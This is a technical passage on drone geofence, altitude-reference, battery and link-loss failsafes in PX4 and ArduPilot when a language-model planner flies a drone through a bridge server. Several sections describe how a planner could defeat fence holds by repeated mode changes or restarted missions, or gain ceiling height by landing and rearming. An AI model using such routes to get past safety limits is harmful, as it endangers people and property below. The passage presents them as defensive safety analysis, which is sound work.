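If satellite positioning fails completely, both autopilots stop relying on the fence and bring the flight to an end in some other way.

On Copter, the EKF failsafe triggers when the position estimate becomes unreliable. If the drone also loses its satellite fix, ArduPilot disables the fence. In an autonomous mode the drone switches to Land, because without a known position the autopilot can't keep it from travelling far outside the fence. A pilot can take over by selecting a manual mode. ArduPilot tells operators who use a fence to leave both the EKF failsafe and the pre-arm satellite check enabled.

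An altitude limit can trigger even when the drone hasn't crossed it. If the operator has set a ceiling relative to the terrain and Copter can't work out its height above the terrain in flight, ArduPilot treats the ceiling as breached and takes the fence action.

PX4 declares the position lost if no sensor has provided a usable speed or horizontal position for too long or, for hovering aircraft, if the estimated horizontal error exceeds a threshold. A camera that tracks the ground counts as a sensor for this purpose, so a drone with one may keep a usable estimate without satellites. If the position is lost in an autonomous mode, PX4 tries Return, Land and Descend in that order.

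None of these actions keeps the drone inside its fence. If it loses its position estimate above the playground, it may land there. In Descend mode it can't hold its horizontal position, so wind can push it sideways. The development version can terminate the flight instead of descending, an option meant for uncrewed aircraft with a parachute.

A wrong position that looks valid is more dangerous, because it triggers no failsafe. Suppose interference shifts the estimate 15 metres south of the drone's true location. The drone is then already 15 metres inside the playground when PX4 registers the crossing. If it needs 24 metres to stop, it ends up 39 metres inside, while the ground station shows it only 24 metres inside.

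Version 1.18 of PX4 can compare the positions reported by two satellite receivers. By default, it only issues a warning when they differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically for at least 2 seconds in flight. This could catch the 15-metre shift if it affected only one receiver, but not an error that shifts both positions by the same amount. PX4 takes stronger action only if the operator has configured such an action and set the aircraft to require two receivers.

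### Can a planner cause one breach after another?

If a planner repeats a destination that PX4 or Copter has refused, the autopilot refuses it again, so the repetition doesn't cause a breach. Repeated breaches require a command that the autopilot accepts.

A stored mission is one way to cause repeated breaches. On a PX4 board without the leg check, the mission across the playground passes inspection, the drone breaches the fence, and the fence action brings it home. If the planner treats the interruption as a temporary fault and restarts the mission, PX4 runs the same inspection and accepts it again. Because the drone has been back inside the permitted area, its next crossing counts as a new breach. At 12 m/s, it flies about 24 metres into the playground each time. The cycle can continue until another failsafe, such as low battery, ends it.

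Under external control, the drone can take a new command without first returning home. Suppose the planner streams a northward velocity, PX4 switches to Hold at the fence, and the planner's next tool call makes the bridge server request Offboard mode again. Under PX4's general failsafe rule, that mode switch can end the hold, and the drone then continues outward from where it stopped.

PX4 may not react again while the drone remains outside. For the contingency geofence, PX4 repeats the action only "the next time the vehicle breaches", which implies that the drone must first go back inside. If the ordinary fence works the same way, then after one override PX4 won't react to that fence again until the drone re-enters. If both boundaries are active, the outer fence still triggers one more reaction after someone overrides the inner one.

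On Copter, the number of overrides needed to fly a given distance past a fence depends on the fence's shape. With a 100-metre cylinder, the drone reacts at 100 metres and again every 20 metres beyond that. A bridge server that returns it to Guided mode after every reaction could take it 200 metres past the fence in ten overrides. With a polygon, one override would be enough, as it was for the pilot in the forum thread. Plane's default lock would block the first mode change.

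PX4 can begin a hold to give a person time to react, but a planner could end it before the person intervenes. The hosted models in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials typically chose their next action within about three seconds.

Copter's optional lock would stop the planner, but it also blocks the pilot's mode changes until the drone is back inside. The user who asked about this option in *Flightmode Change After Geofence Breach* was worried about this and suggested a setting that would block automatic mode changes but allow manual ones. An operator can get a similar result by having the bridge server refuse the planner's mode changes during a breach and leaving the remote control connected directly to the autopilot. The server can detect a breach from ArduPilot's `FENCE_STATUS` message, which shows whether the drone is outside the fence and how many breaches have occurred on the flight.

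## From what point is a drone's altitude limit measured?

PX4 and ArduPilot both measure an altitude ceiling from the home position by default, but only ArduPilot documents a way to change this. On flat ground, height above home is nearly the same as height above the ground. Over hills, the two heights can differ by a hundred metres or more, so a drone can fly well above its legal limit, or into a hillside, without breaching its ceiling.

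### Three heights for one drone

Suppose a drone takes off from a hilltop 380 metres above sea level, climbs 50 metres and flies level over a valley whose floor is at 300 metres. Three different numbers now describe its altitude correctly:

- Its height above takeoff is 50 metres. ArduPilot's *Understanding Altitude in ArduPilot* explains that ground stations display this figure as the vehicle's altitude.
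- Its height above sea level is 430 metres.
- Its height above ground, the distance to whatever is directly below, is 130 metres.

SPH Engineering's *Altitude*, a manual page for the ground-control program UgCS, gives the conversions for PX4:

height above sea level = takeoff altitude + height above takeoff

height above ground = height above sea level − terrain elevation below the drone

For the drone over the valley, that is 380 + 50 = 430, and 430 − 300 = 130. Only the height above the ground changed when the drone left the hilltop, rising from 50 to 130 without the pilot or the planner commanding a climb.

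PX4 and ArduPilot both report height above home and height above sea level. SPH Engineering's UgCS displays PX4's height above home as "raw altitude", but uses only the height above sea level from ArduPilot. It can therefore present altitude differently for two drones in the same field. Similarly, if a bridge server gives the planner an altitude without naming its reference, the model has to infer what the altitude is measured from.

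### Where the numbers come from

A barometer gives height above takeoff. Air pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of climb near sea level, so the autopilot can treat the pressure at the launch point as zero height and convert later drops into metres. If the weather changes the pressure by 1 hectopascal during the flight, the altitude reading is wrong by about 8 metres.

Temperature also affects the barometer's altitude reading. On the ArduPilot quadcopter described earlier, the barometer had warmed by about 10 °C, so cooling back to its starting temperature would produce a false climb of 5 to 9 metres. The autopilot would descend to correct for it, leaving the drone too low by the same amount. It would also register a ceiling breach while the drone was still below the ceiling. If a planner commanded a hover at 6 metres, the drone could end up within a metre of the ground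 or on it.

Ramos Silva and Burke found an error of the opposite sign on their PX4 quadcopter. Its altitude estimate drifted while the armed drone waited on the ground, and the error remained during the flight. A drone with this fault is higher than its display shows, so it can pass its ceiling before the autopilot detects a breach. The drift has more time to build up if a slow model arms the drone and then takes several turns to command takeoff.

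PX4's release notes for version 1.17 list an automatic calibration of the barometer against satellite height. This should help with a steady offset, but the corrected altitude can be no more accurate than the satellite height used to correct it.

Satellite positioning gives height above sea level. The receiver first calculates its height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical approximation of the Earth's shape, and then corrects this with a geoid, a model of mean sea level. The two surfaces can be tens of metres apart. Satellite positioning is usually less accurate vertically than horizontally, because every satellite in view is above the receiver.

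Several competing geoids exist. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, concludes in a design note that "sea level" in MAVLink probably means whichever geoid the drone's satellite receiver has installed, but marks this as unconfirmed. If software takes a ground elevation from a map based on one geoid and subtracts it from an altitude based on another, the result is off by the difference between the two geoids.

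A rangefinder measures height above ground directly, by timing the echo of a pulse it sends downwards. The reading doesn't depend on home or sea level, but it is the distance to whatever is below the drone, which may be a roof. Rangefinders also have a short range. ArduPilot normally recommends using one as an input to the altitude estimate only indoors.

When the ground is out of a rangefinder's range, the autopilot needs a terrain database, a stored grid of ground elevations, to work out height above ground. It subtracts the ground elevation below the drone from the drone's height above sea level, so an error in either number affects the result. According to ArduPilot, terrain elevations only sometimes include buildings and other additions to the ground.

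ArduPilot's Kalman filter measures altitude from a point called the EKF origin, which the autopilot sets during start-up on the ground. The home position is usually at the same point at first. A user can move home during the flight, but the origin stays where it is unless someone deliberately resets it.

### Which reference the ceilings use

PX4's ceiling is the height of the cylinder around home. DeltaQuad warns people who operate its aircraft that the maximum altitude is measured from the takeoff location, not from the ground below, and that they need to take special care where the ground elevation varies.

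PX4's breach message also shows that the ceiling is measured from home. In the forum thread *Max altitude Fence has no mercy*, a user describes a simulated drone with a 300-foot ceiling and flight termination as the fence action. PX4 would not start a mission at 450 feet but accepted one at exactly 300 feet. When the drone reached 300 feet, PX4 terminated the flight with the message "Maximum altitude above home exceeded by 0.0m". A target can therefore pass the advance check and still cause a breach, so a planner should stay below the ceiling by at least the altitude error the operator expects.

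ArduPilot measures its altitude ceiling from home by default, according to its current fence documentation, and earlier releases did the same. The parameter `FENCE_ALT_MAX_TP` can change the reference to sea level, the EKF origin or the terrain, and `FENCE_ALT_MIN_TP` does the same for the minimum altitude. When Josephjj (2021) asked on the project's forum which altitude the fence used, another user answered that it was height above home. Josephjj then tried it in simulation and thought it was height above sea level.

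The choice matters most when a drone lands somewhere else and takes off again, because arming moves the home position. In the table, a drone flies from the 380-metre hilltop over the valley, lands on the valley floor at 300 metres, stays switched on, and arms again. Each ceiling lets it climb to 120 metres above the hilltop on the first flight.

| Ceiling | Greatest height above the valley floor, first flight | After arming again in the valley |
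|---|---|---|
| 120 m above home | 200 m | 120 m |
| 500 m above sea level | 200 m | 200 m |
| 120 m above the EKF origin | 200 m | 200 m |
| 120 m above terrain | 120 m | 120 m |

The opposite trip raises a ceiling measured from home. A drone that takes off from the valley floor with a 120-metre ceiling can reach 420 metres above sea level. If it lands on the hilltop and arms again, it can reach 500 metres. A planner can gain those 80 metres by landing on the way, without changing any parameter. Measuring the ceiling from sea level or from the EKF origin prevents this, provided nobody resets the origin.

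### The legal limits follow the ground

The usual legal limits, both measured from the ground, are 400 feet (about 122 metres) in the United States and 120 metres in the European Union. In *Fence max alt in terrain frame*, an ArduPilot user pointed out that the US Part 107 rules and EU regulations 2019/945 and 2019/947 all measure height this way, while the fence measured it from the takeoff point. The user wanted to fly up a mountain, which was legal as long as the drone stayed close enough to the slope, but the fence would have stopped the flight partway. The user had therefore left the fence off, leaving no protection against accidentally flying too high.

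Flying from high ground towards low ground causes the opposite problem. If the hilltop launch point is 80 metres above the valley floor, a ceiling set at the EU's figure of 120 metres but measured from home lets the drone fly 120 + 80 = 200 metres above the valley floor without a breach. Over the valley, the drone passes the legal limit at 40 metres above home.

An operator who has only a home-based ceiling can make it safe for the whole area by subtracting the largest drop in the terrain:

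ceiling above home = legal limit − (home elevation − lowest ground elevation)

Here the formula gives 120 − 80 = 40 metres. The drone then stays legal over the valley but can't climb above 40 metres over the hilltop, where 120 would be allowed. If the ground drops by 120 metres or more anywhere inside the fence, the formula gives a ceiling of zero or less, and the operator has to shrink the fence or use a limit that follows the terrain.

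### A ridge below the ceiling

Suppose now that the drone takes off from the valley floor and the planner sends it across a ridge 100 metres higher than the launch point. The planner has chosen an altitude of 90 metres above takeoff, which is 30 metres below the 120-metre ceiling. But it is also 10 metres below the top of the ridge, so the drone flies into the slope.

No geofence triggers, because the drone is inside its radius and below its ceiling until the collision. PX4's advance check doesn't help, because a ridge isn't part of the fence unless someone has drawn an exclusion area around it. A more accurate position estimate wouldn't help either, because even a height above home that is accurate to the centimetre gives no information about the ground ahead.

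The ceiling can also rule out the safe route. To cross the ridge with 30 metres of clearance, the drone has to fly 130 metres above home. This is legal because the drone is only 30 metres above the ground there, but it exceeds the ceiling. If the planner's command is refused at 130 metres and it tries again at 110, the new command is accepted but leaves only 10 metres of clearance. An altitude error of the size described above could use up nearly all of that.

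An exclusion area around high ground works on both autopilots. The drone must go around it, so the protection no longer depends on the planner choosing the right height. The operator has to know where the high ground is and leave room for the drone to stop.

### "50 metres" above what?

A command can also contain a sensible altitude measured from the wrong point. MAVLink lets the sender specify that point with a code called a frame. According to DroneUp, a target can be a height above sea level, home or the ground. DroneServer also had to handle north-east-down coordinates, in which the third number is the distance in metres below the origin, so a point 20 metres above the origin has a third coordinate of −20.

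For each frame, the table shows how to command a height of 20 metres above a level field and the result of sending the plain number 20. The field is 300 metres above sea level, and home and the origin are both in it.

| Frame | Correct number | Target if the number is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Above sea level | 320 | 280 m underground |
| Above home | 20 | 20 m above the field |
| Above ground | 20 | 20 m above the field |
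| North-east-down | −20 | 20 m underground |

If a person asks for "50 metres" at this field and the software sends 50 as a height above sea level, the target is 250 metres underground. A drone that accepts the command descends until it hits the ground. A 120-metre ceiling doesn't block the command, because the target is 370 metres below the ceiling. Neither autopilot applies a minimum altitude by default.

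The reverse mistake is easier to catch. If the planner correctly calculates 350 metres above sea level but the software labels it as height above home, the target is 230 metres over the ceiling and PX4 refuses it. The ceiling gives no such protection when a height above home is used as a sea-level altitude.

Testing near the coast can hide the dangerous version of this mistake. At a field 5 metres above sea level, a drone sent to 50 metres above sea level flies 45 metres above the ground. A tester could easily mistake the 5-metre difference for sensor error. The same software would crash the drone at the field 300 metres above sea level.

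The frame may not have the expected effect on every command. In *Mavros*, a question on a robotics forum, Amanoo (2022) described a simulated PX4 quadcopter that took its altitude for circling a point as height above sea level. Amanoo could not get it to use a relative height, and so might have had to enter something like 500 metres, depending on the location. The cause could have been PX4, MAVROS (the software that connects ROS programs to MAVLink) or the way Amanoo sent the command. An operator can check how a particular setup behaves by running each type of command in a simulation whose home position is far above sea level.

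### Reference errors in DroneServer

While building DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke confused height above sea level, height above home and the downward coordinate in the server's code. Five times, this turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. Because the errors were in the bridge server, the drone could have received a target below the ground even if the model had chosen the right height and the right tool.

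In one of the five cases, the zero point had moved, because the autopilot resets it to the drone's location each time the drone arms. Suppose, for example, that a server connects while the drone is at the 300-metre field and stores 300 metres as the home elevation. The drone flies to a plateau at 330 metres, lands and arms again. The planner then asks for 20 metres above home, and the server adds 20 to its stored value and sends 320 metres above sea level, which is 10 metres below the surface of the plateau. If the drone had landed 30 metres lower than the field, the same calculation would have sent it to 50 metres above the new home.

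The moving zero point also caused four defects in DroneServer's safety code, which Ramos Silva and Burke fixed with one helper function. A safety check that uses the old home elevation makes the same error as the command it is checking, so it can approve an underground target. A related defect was still open when they published. The server records its launch reference when it connects, so the reference is out of date if the drone last armed somewhere else.

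DroneServer also has separate tools for targets in different reference frames, because Ramos Silva and Burke regard a wrong guess about the frame as a flight-safety error. The tool's name shows which frame the model chose. The model still has to interpret the request, and people rarely say what the altitude is measured from. One test prompt asked for "20 metres above the ground" and another simply for "20 metres", which mean the same thing over a level field but not over the ridge.

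### Flying at a fixed height above the terrain

Terrain following changes the drone's target altitude as the ground rises and falls. If the planner sets a height of 30 metres above terrain for the flight across the ridge, the drone starts 30 metres above home and climbs to 130 metres above home at the top, staying about 30 metres above the ground throughout.

When the `TERRAIN_ENABLE` parameter is on, ArduPilot gets terrain elevations from an SD card on the drone or from the ground station. If the ground station is the only source, a lost link can leave the drone without elevations for the ground ahead. Copter can follow terrain in Auto mode, which flies stored missions, and in Guided mode, which can take single destinations from a planner.

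The drone also has to climb fast enough. On a slope that rises 1 metre for every 4 metres forward, a drone flying at 12 m/s needs to climb at 3 m/s. One that can climb at only 2.5 m/s has to slow down, or it loses half a metre of clearance every second.

With a downward rangefinder, Copter can correct for small features that a database misses, which ArduPilot calls surface tracking. If the drone passes over an object 1 metre tall, the autopilot raises the target altitude by 1 metre. If the readings change by more than 2 metres for three reports, the autopilot ignores the rangefinder and holds the current estimated altitude. This prevents sudden climbs and descents, but ArduPilot warns that a drone quickly approaching something tall may hit it.

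During terrain following, the ground station still shows estimated altitude relative to the origin. A planner that commanded 30 metres above the terrain will therefore get a reading of about 130 metres at the top of the ridge. If it doesn't account for the different reference point, it may treat the drone as 100 metres too high and order a descent into the ridge.

Terrain following can also conflict with a ceiling measured from home. A drone that follows rising ground to 130 metres above home breaches a 120-metre ceiling, even though it is flying as the planner commanded. The operator has to either raise the ceiling or measure it from the terrain too.

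### Limits that follow the terrain

Setting `FENCE_ALT_MAX_TP` to 3 makes ArduPilot measure the ceiling from the ground below the drone. A 120-metre ceiling is then 120 metres above the ground over the hilltop, the valley and the ridge, which matches the legal limits much better. This setting also removes the reason the forum user gave for flying without a fence.

A drone can breach a terrain-based ceiling without climbing if its planner sends heights above home. For example, a drone flying level 60 metres above the top of an 80-metre cliff is 140 metres above the ground once it crosses the edge. Sending target heights relative to terrain avoids this on gentle slopes, but at a sheer cliff the drone still needs time to descend.

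For the ridge, the minimum altitude is the more useful limit. With `FENCE_ALT_MIN_TP` at 3 and a minimum of 20 metres, a drone flying level at 90 metres above home breaches the fence where the ground has risen by 70 metres. If the slope rises by *s* metres for each metre forward, the drone is then 20/*s* metres from hitting it. A drone at 12 m/s needs about 35 metres to stop, so it stops in time on a slope of 1 in 4, where it has 80 metres, but hits the hillside on a slope of 1 in 1, where it has only 20.

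With these limits set, ArduPilot will not arm until terrain data is available, and it treats losing that data in flight as a breach. Older firmware may not have the two reference parameters, so the operator should confirm that they exist on the aircraft.

The database also has to match the drone's own altitude. In *Question about height_amsl() when it's 'corrected'*, ArduPilot users discuss an option that shifts all terrain elevations to match the drone's altitude at home. If the drone reports 10 metres at home and the database has 5, ArduPilot adds 5 metres to every elevation. This removes a constant offset, but it can't correct a database error that exists only at the ridge.

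The correction assumes that home is at ground level. If the drone takes off from a roof 10 metres high, the correction raises all the terrain by 10 metres. A 120-metre ceiling that used the corrected elevations would then let the drone fly 130 metres above the real ground. A minimum altitude would trigger 10 metres early, which errs on the side of safety.

PX4's fence documentation describes no terrain-based ceiling or minimum. A bridge server can add one by calculating the height above ground at the target and at closely spaced points along the way:

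height above ground = home elevation + commanded height above home − terrain elevation

The three mistakes in this section give results of 200 metres over the valley, −10 metres at the ridge and −250 metres at the field. A server that required a result between 20 and 120 metres would refuse all three. The server must read the current home position from the autopilot before every calculation, because a stored value can be out of date after the drone lands and arms again.

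## When do battery, link-loss and return-to-home failsafes take over?

Most failsafes send the drone to its home position, which is also the point from which the autopilots measure a ceiling by default. PX4 and ArduPilot can start that return without a command from the planner when the battery runs low or a link is lost. The return can start too late because a fixed battery threshold ignores distance. It can also fail to start if the language model stops answering while the bridge server is still connected, because the autopilot can't detect that.

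### The flight home

A returning drone normally climbs first to clear trees and buildings, then flies level to its destination and lands. The table compares the defaults in PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)* and ArduPilot's *RTL Mode*. A rally point is an alternative landing place that the operator has stored.

| | PX4 multirotor | ArduPilot Copter |
|---|---|---|
| Return altitude | 60 m (`RTL_RETURN_ALT`) | 15 m (`RTL_ALT_M`) |
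| If the drone is already higher | Stays at its current height | Stays at its current height |
| Destination | Home or a rally point, whichever is nearer | Nearest rally point if any exist, otherwise home |
| Route | Straight line; around fences in the development version | Straight line, unless a path planner is on |
| On arrival | Lands | Lands |

Both autopilots can shorten the climb when the drone is close to home. Copter multiplies the distance from home by `RTL_CONE_SLOPE`, which is 3 by default, and limits the climb to the result. With a return altitude of 15 metres, the limit applies only within 5 metres of home. If the operator lowers the slope to 0.5, it applies out to 30 metres, and a drone 10 metres away climbs only to 5 metres. A shorter climb saves battery but takes the drone past nearby trees at a lower height.

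If `RTL_ALT_FINAL_M` is above zero, Copter descends to that height over home and hovers instead of landing. After a low-battery return, the drone hovers until its battery runs out unless another failsafe or a person lands it first.

### What the return doesn't look for

Neither default return searches for obstacles, so the operator has to choose a return altitude that clears everything between home and any place the planner might send the drone.

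In the earlier example, a ridge rises 100 metres above the launch point. Suppose the planner flies the drone over it at 130 metres above home and descends to 40 metres on the far side, where the radio link fails. With the default settings, PX4 climbs to 60 metres and hits the ridge 40 metres below its top. Copter is already above its 15-metre minimum, so it stays at 40 metres and hits the ridge lower down.

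Raising the return altitude to 130 metres fixes this on PX4. On Copter, an enabled altitude fence keeps the return below the ceiling, so a 120-metre ceiling leaves less than 20 metres of clearance over the ridge. Setting `RTL_ALT_TYPE` to terrain works better there, because the drone then measures its return altitude from the ground below it.

PX4's documentation pages on return mode don't describe such a limit. With a 50-metre ceiling and the default return altitude of 60 metres, a PX4 drone would apparently climb above the ceiling on its way home. Operators should set the return altitude below the ceiling and test the two settings together in simulation.

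ArduPilot also warns that Copter relies mainly on its barometer during a return. If air pressure falls by 1 hectopascal, the drone returns about 8 metres too low, more than half the default return altitude of 15 metres.

The straight line home can cross a fence as well. Suppose the planner has taken the drone around the school playground to the permitted point on the far side, and a low battery then triggers a return. By default, Copter flies straight back across the exclusion area. Turning on either path planner that uses Dijkstra's algorithm makes it fly around the area.

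PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* describes a similar feature in PX4's development version. While the drone flies normally, the autopilot keeps recalculating the shortest horizontal route home that respects the fences. If a return starts while the drone is in breach, it first flies to the last recorded point where it wasn't. PX4 falls back to a straight line in these cases:

- The destination lies inside an exclusion area, or the safety margins leave no open route to it.
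- The fence is too complex. PX4 allows 100 nodes by default and counts each circle as 8 and each polygon as at least its number of corners, so 13 circles are already too many.

The fence action still applies during a return. If the drone crosses the playground on its way home and that action is Land, PX4 lands it there.

The default return also does not check whether the landing place is clear. ArduPilot relies on home being unobstructed and away from people, which the person who launched the drone can arrange. But arming the drone again moves home to its current location. If a planner lands the drone at a customer's address 2 kilometres away and then takes off again, a later low-battery return goes back to the customer's address. If Copter gets its first satellite fix in the air, it sets home at that point, whatever lies below.

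### When the planner's mission becomes the way home

PX4's `RTL_TYPE` parameter offers seven kinds of return, two of which use the stored mission as the route. Those two suit an operator who has planned a safe corridor, but if a language model planned the mission, the safety of the return depends on the same waypoints that may have caused the problem.

With type 2, a drone flying a mission with a landing sequence continues forward through the remaining waypoints, skipping delays, and lands at the end. If the battery drops to its return level at waypoint 3 of 16, the return includes 13 more waypoints. If the mission has no landing sequence, the drone flies the waypoints in reverse.

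Type 4 chooses between going forward and turning back by counting mission items instead of measuring distance. It could therefore fly two remaining legs of a kilometre each rather than five short legs back to home. Neither type plans a route around fences.

With type 5, the drone returns only to rally points. If there are none, PX4 blocks takeoff, and a multirotor already in the air lands where it is. Type 6 takes the battery into account and can send the drone to a rally point when home is out of reach.

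### Fixed battery levels

PX4's simplest battery failsafe has three thresholds, each a percentage of charge left. PX4 issues a warning at the highest. With the recommended setting, the drone returns when charge reaches the middle threshold, `BAT_CRIT_THR`, and lands where it is when charge reaches the lowest, `BAT_EMERGEN_THR`. By default PX4 also prevents arming below the middle threshold, so a planner can't land on a low battery and immediately take off again.

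ArduPilot's battery failsafe can trigger on voltage, remaining capacity or both. *Safety Setup (ArduPilot)*, from the manual for the widely used ground-control program QGroundControl, lists a low and a critical threshold for each, and setting a threshold to zero disables it. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* suggests a return at the low threshold and a landing at the critical one. The action can also be "None", which is the default for ground vehicles according to ArduPilot's *Rover Failsafes*, so it is worth checking the action set on a Copter before relying on either threshold.

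Battery voltage sags when the motors work hard and recovers when they ease off. ArduPilot triggers its low-battery failsafe only after the voltage has stayed below a threshold for a set time. Each recovery above the threshold restarts the timer, so a voltage that hovers around the threshold can delay the failsafe.

The capacity threshold is the charge that must remain, not the charge the drone may use. If an operator with a 16,000 mAh battery enters 12,800 as the amount to use, the drone will turn back after using only 3,200 mAh. Entering 3,200 to make the drone turn back after using that amount is more dangerous, because it won't turn back until only 3,200 mAh is left.

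### A 3-kilometre flight downwind

Suppose a drone has a 5,000 mAh battery and draws 15 amps on average, so a full charge lasts 5/15 of an hour, or 20 minutes. It is 3 kilometres downwind of home, and against the wind it can cover only 5 metres of ground per second. The flight home takes

3,000 / 5 = 600 seconds = 10 minutes,

which is half the battery. The drone therefore has to turn back with at least 50% left, before any allowance for the climb, the landing or a reserve.

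If the operator has set the return level at 10%, the drone turns back with two minutes of flight left. It can cover 600 metres in that time, so the battery runs out 2.4 kilometres from home. If the emergency level is 5%, the drone lands one minute after turning back, 2.7 kilometres from home, on whatever is below it.

The share of the battery that a return needs is

*d* / (*v* × *T*),

where *d* is the distance home, *v* the ground speed on the way back and *T* the flight time on a full battery. The next table applies this to a drone that flies at 10 m/s through the air. It assumes a constant power draw and ignores the climb and the landing.

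| Wind | Battery used flying 3 km downwind | Battery needed to return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 m/s | 21% | 31% | 52% |
| 5 m/s | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 8 m/s | 14% | 125% | 139% |

A stronger tailwind on the outward flight reduces the battery used on the way out but increases the battery needed to return. In an 8 m/s wind, the drone arrives with 86% of its battery left but can't get home. A planner that checks only the battery percentage would get its best reading on this flight.

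Raising the fixed threshold is a poor remedy. It would have to be above 50% to save the drone in a 5 m/s wind, which would end every flight at half charge, even those within 100 metres of home.

### PX4's distance-aware return

PX4 can instead turn the drone back when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return. It estimates the return time along the current return path, including the climb, descent and landing, and adds a safety margin through `RTL_TIME_FACTOR` and `RTL_TIME_MARGIN`. When PX4 measures the battery itself, it calculates the remaining flight time as

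charge left × capacity / average current.

At 50% charge in the example, this gives 0.5 × 5 / 15 of an hour, or 10 minutes. If the return takes 10 minutes and the safety margin raises that to 12 minutes, the drone turns back at 60%. Once the return has started, PX4 doesn't cancel it even if the estimate improves.

PX4's failsafe documentation doesn't specify whether the estimate allows for wind. If PX4 used a ground speed of 10 m/s for the return, it would calculate a 5-minute flight before adding the margin and turn back at 25% charge. The drone would then run out of power halfway home. An operator should compare the estimate with a real flight into the wind, or set a margin large enough for the strongest wind the drone may fly in.

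The failsafe acts only if `COM_LOW_BAT_ACT` is 3 or, in the development version, 4. With other settings PX4 only warns that a return is advisable. Even with the right setting, this failsafe never triggers, and PX4 gives no warning, in these cases:

- PX4 measures the battery, but `BATn_CAPACITY` is still at its unset default of −1.
- The battery communicates with PX4 digitally but doesn't report the data needed for an estimate of flight time.
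- PX4 has no valid home position or global position estimate.
- The return type is 2 or 4 and a valid mission is loaded, because PX4 doesn't estimate the time needed to fly that mission.

In any of these cases, the drone in the example keeps flying when its battery drops below 50%, and no message is sent. Only the fixed battery levels can still trigger a failsafe, so the drone turns back at 10% and lands 2.7 kilometres from home. A bridge server can catch the most common causes before takeoff by reading the capacity, failsafe action and return type from the autopilot and refusing to arm if they are incompatible.

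PX4's maximum flight time, `COM_FLT_TIME_MAX`, doesn't depend on a battery estimate and can serve as a backup. In the example, a limit of 480 seconds would send the drone home after 8 minutes with 60% of its charge left. But the time is counted from takeoff, so the limit is too long if the drone started with a partly used battery.

The return type also affects when the distance-aware failsafe triggers. With type 6, PX4 uses the shorter of the return times to home and to the nearest eligible rally point. Reaching a rally point 1 kilometre upwind of the drone takes 200 seconds, or 17% of the battery. PX4 can then wait until the battery falls to about 17% plus the margin before sending the drone there. By then home is far out of reach, but this is safe if someone has kept the rally point clear.

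### What counts as a lost link?

A drone commanded by a language model depends on several connections, and the autopilot monitors only some of them.

The ground-station heartbeat is a short MAVLink message that a ground-control program or bridge server sends at regular intervals. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, Copter triggers its ground-station failsafe after a set time without a heartbeat, by default 5 seconds. Depending on `FS_GCS_ENABLE`, the drone then ignores the loss, lands, brakes, returns home, or retraces its outward route. PX4 has an equivalent failsafe, with the timeout set by `COM_DL_LOSS_T` and the action by `NAV_DLL_ACT`.

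Copter's failsafe stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected. The operator can exempt stored missions, so that a survey continues without a link. ArduPilot lists no such exemption from this failsafe for Guided mode, which makes sense because the drone has no stored route to finish in that mode.

PX4 has a separate failsafe for losing the stream of external-control targets. `COM_OF_LOSS_T` sets how long PX4 waits after the loss before the failsafe triggers, and `COM_OBL_RC_ACT` sets the mode it then switches to. One option, Position mode, needs a person to steer, so it is unsuitable unless a pilot is holding a remote control.

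A third connection, the pilot's radio, has its own failsafe, which can cause trouble on drones that fly without a remote control. In *Rover GCS Failsafe*, a user had no radio fitted but had left the radio failsafe on. It triggered as soon as the flight controller started and prevented the ground-station failsafe from working. Turning off the radio failsafe fixed this. The thread concerns ArduPilot's firmware for ground vehicles, and a reply noted that Copter's failsafe code is more complex, so the same fault may not exist there.

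The host program and the language model don't communicate over MAVLink. Neither autopilot receives any part of their conversation or has a timeout for it.

### When a stalled model triggers nothing

A model can stop answering because its provider has an outage, the host program crashes, or the conversation reaches a limit on length or cost. The bridge server usually runs as a separate program, so it can keep running after the model stops. If it keeps sending heartbeats, the autopilot still detects a working ground station. The table assumes that the operator has enabled the link failsafes and that no other ground station is connected.

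| What stops | Heartbeat | Autopilot's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Radio or network link to the drone | Stops | Ground-station failsafe |
| Bridge server | Stops | Ground-station failsafe |
| Only the program that streams targets to PX4 | Continues | External-control failsafe |
| Host program, while the bridge server runs | Continues | None |
| Model or its provider | Continues | None |

After the model stops, a drone flying a stored mission continues it. A drone that was given a single destination flies there and hovers until a person intervenes or the battery failsafe triggers.

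Streamed velocities are the worst case, because the program that maintains the stream may keep repeating the model's last choice while the model decides on the next one. The slowest laptop model in the DroneServer trials took a median of 35.3 seconds per decision, during which a drone flying at 2 metres per second would travel 71 metres. If the model never answered, the drone would continue until it reached a fence, an obstacle or its battery limit.

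Ramos Silva and Burke limited the number of turns, running time and cost of each trial. In ten trials, one of these limits ended the conversation while the aircraft was still airborne. They excluded those trials from their scores.

A second source of heartbeats can keep a failsafe from triggering even after the bridge server stops. PX4's failsafe triggers when the last ground station is lost, which suggests that it won't trigger while someone else has a ground-control program connected. *Safety Setup Page (Failsafes)*, which describes ArduPilot's firmware for underwater vehicles, warns that heartbeats from a program on the vehicle's companion computer can have the same effect if that computer uses the ground station's system ID. An operator who runs the bridge server on the drone should check for this problem, since a broken radio link wouldn't interrupt the server's heartbeats.

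The failsafe may also be off, as it was by default in the simulator discussed in *GCS Failsafe does not work (for me)*. An ArduPilot user had enabled it, but when they stopped the program that was sending heartbeats to a simulated drone hovering at 10 metres, the drone was still hovering 10 seconds later. Another user asked whether the autopilot recognised the computer as a ground station or as part of the vehicle. The excerpted exchange doesn't settle the cause, but stopping the server during a simulated flight and waiting longer than the timeout is a good test for any bridge server.

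Detecting a stalled model requires a timer outside the autopilot. For example, the bridge server could order a hold if it receives no tool call for 20 seconds while the model is flying the drone one command at a time. A stored mission needs a different rule, because a model that is working normally may have nothing to do for several minutes.

PX4 does have one timer that can stop a slow model from taking off. It disarms the drone if takeoff doesn't follow soon after arming, within ten seconds on the aircraft at Irvine. Ramos Silva and Burke added their own launch timer during their real flights. It withdrew permission from a slow reasoning model 40 seconds after the go-ahead, while the drone was still on the ground.

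### A mission without its client

The autopilot doesn't react to a lost client (the program that calls the server's tools), which can be an advantage on a long survey. DroneServer therefore has a "managed mission" mode. The client starts the mission with one call and gets a mission number back in under a second. The autopilot flies the stored waypoints, and the server tracks progress. A new client can use the number to rejoin later.

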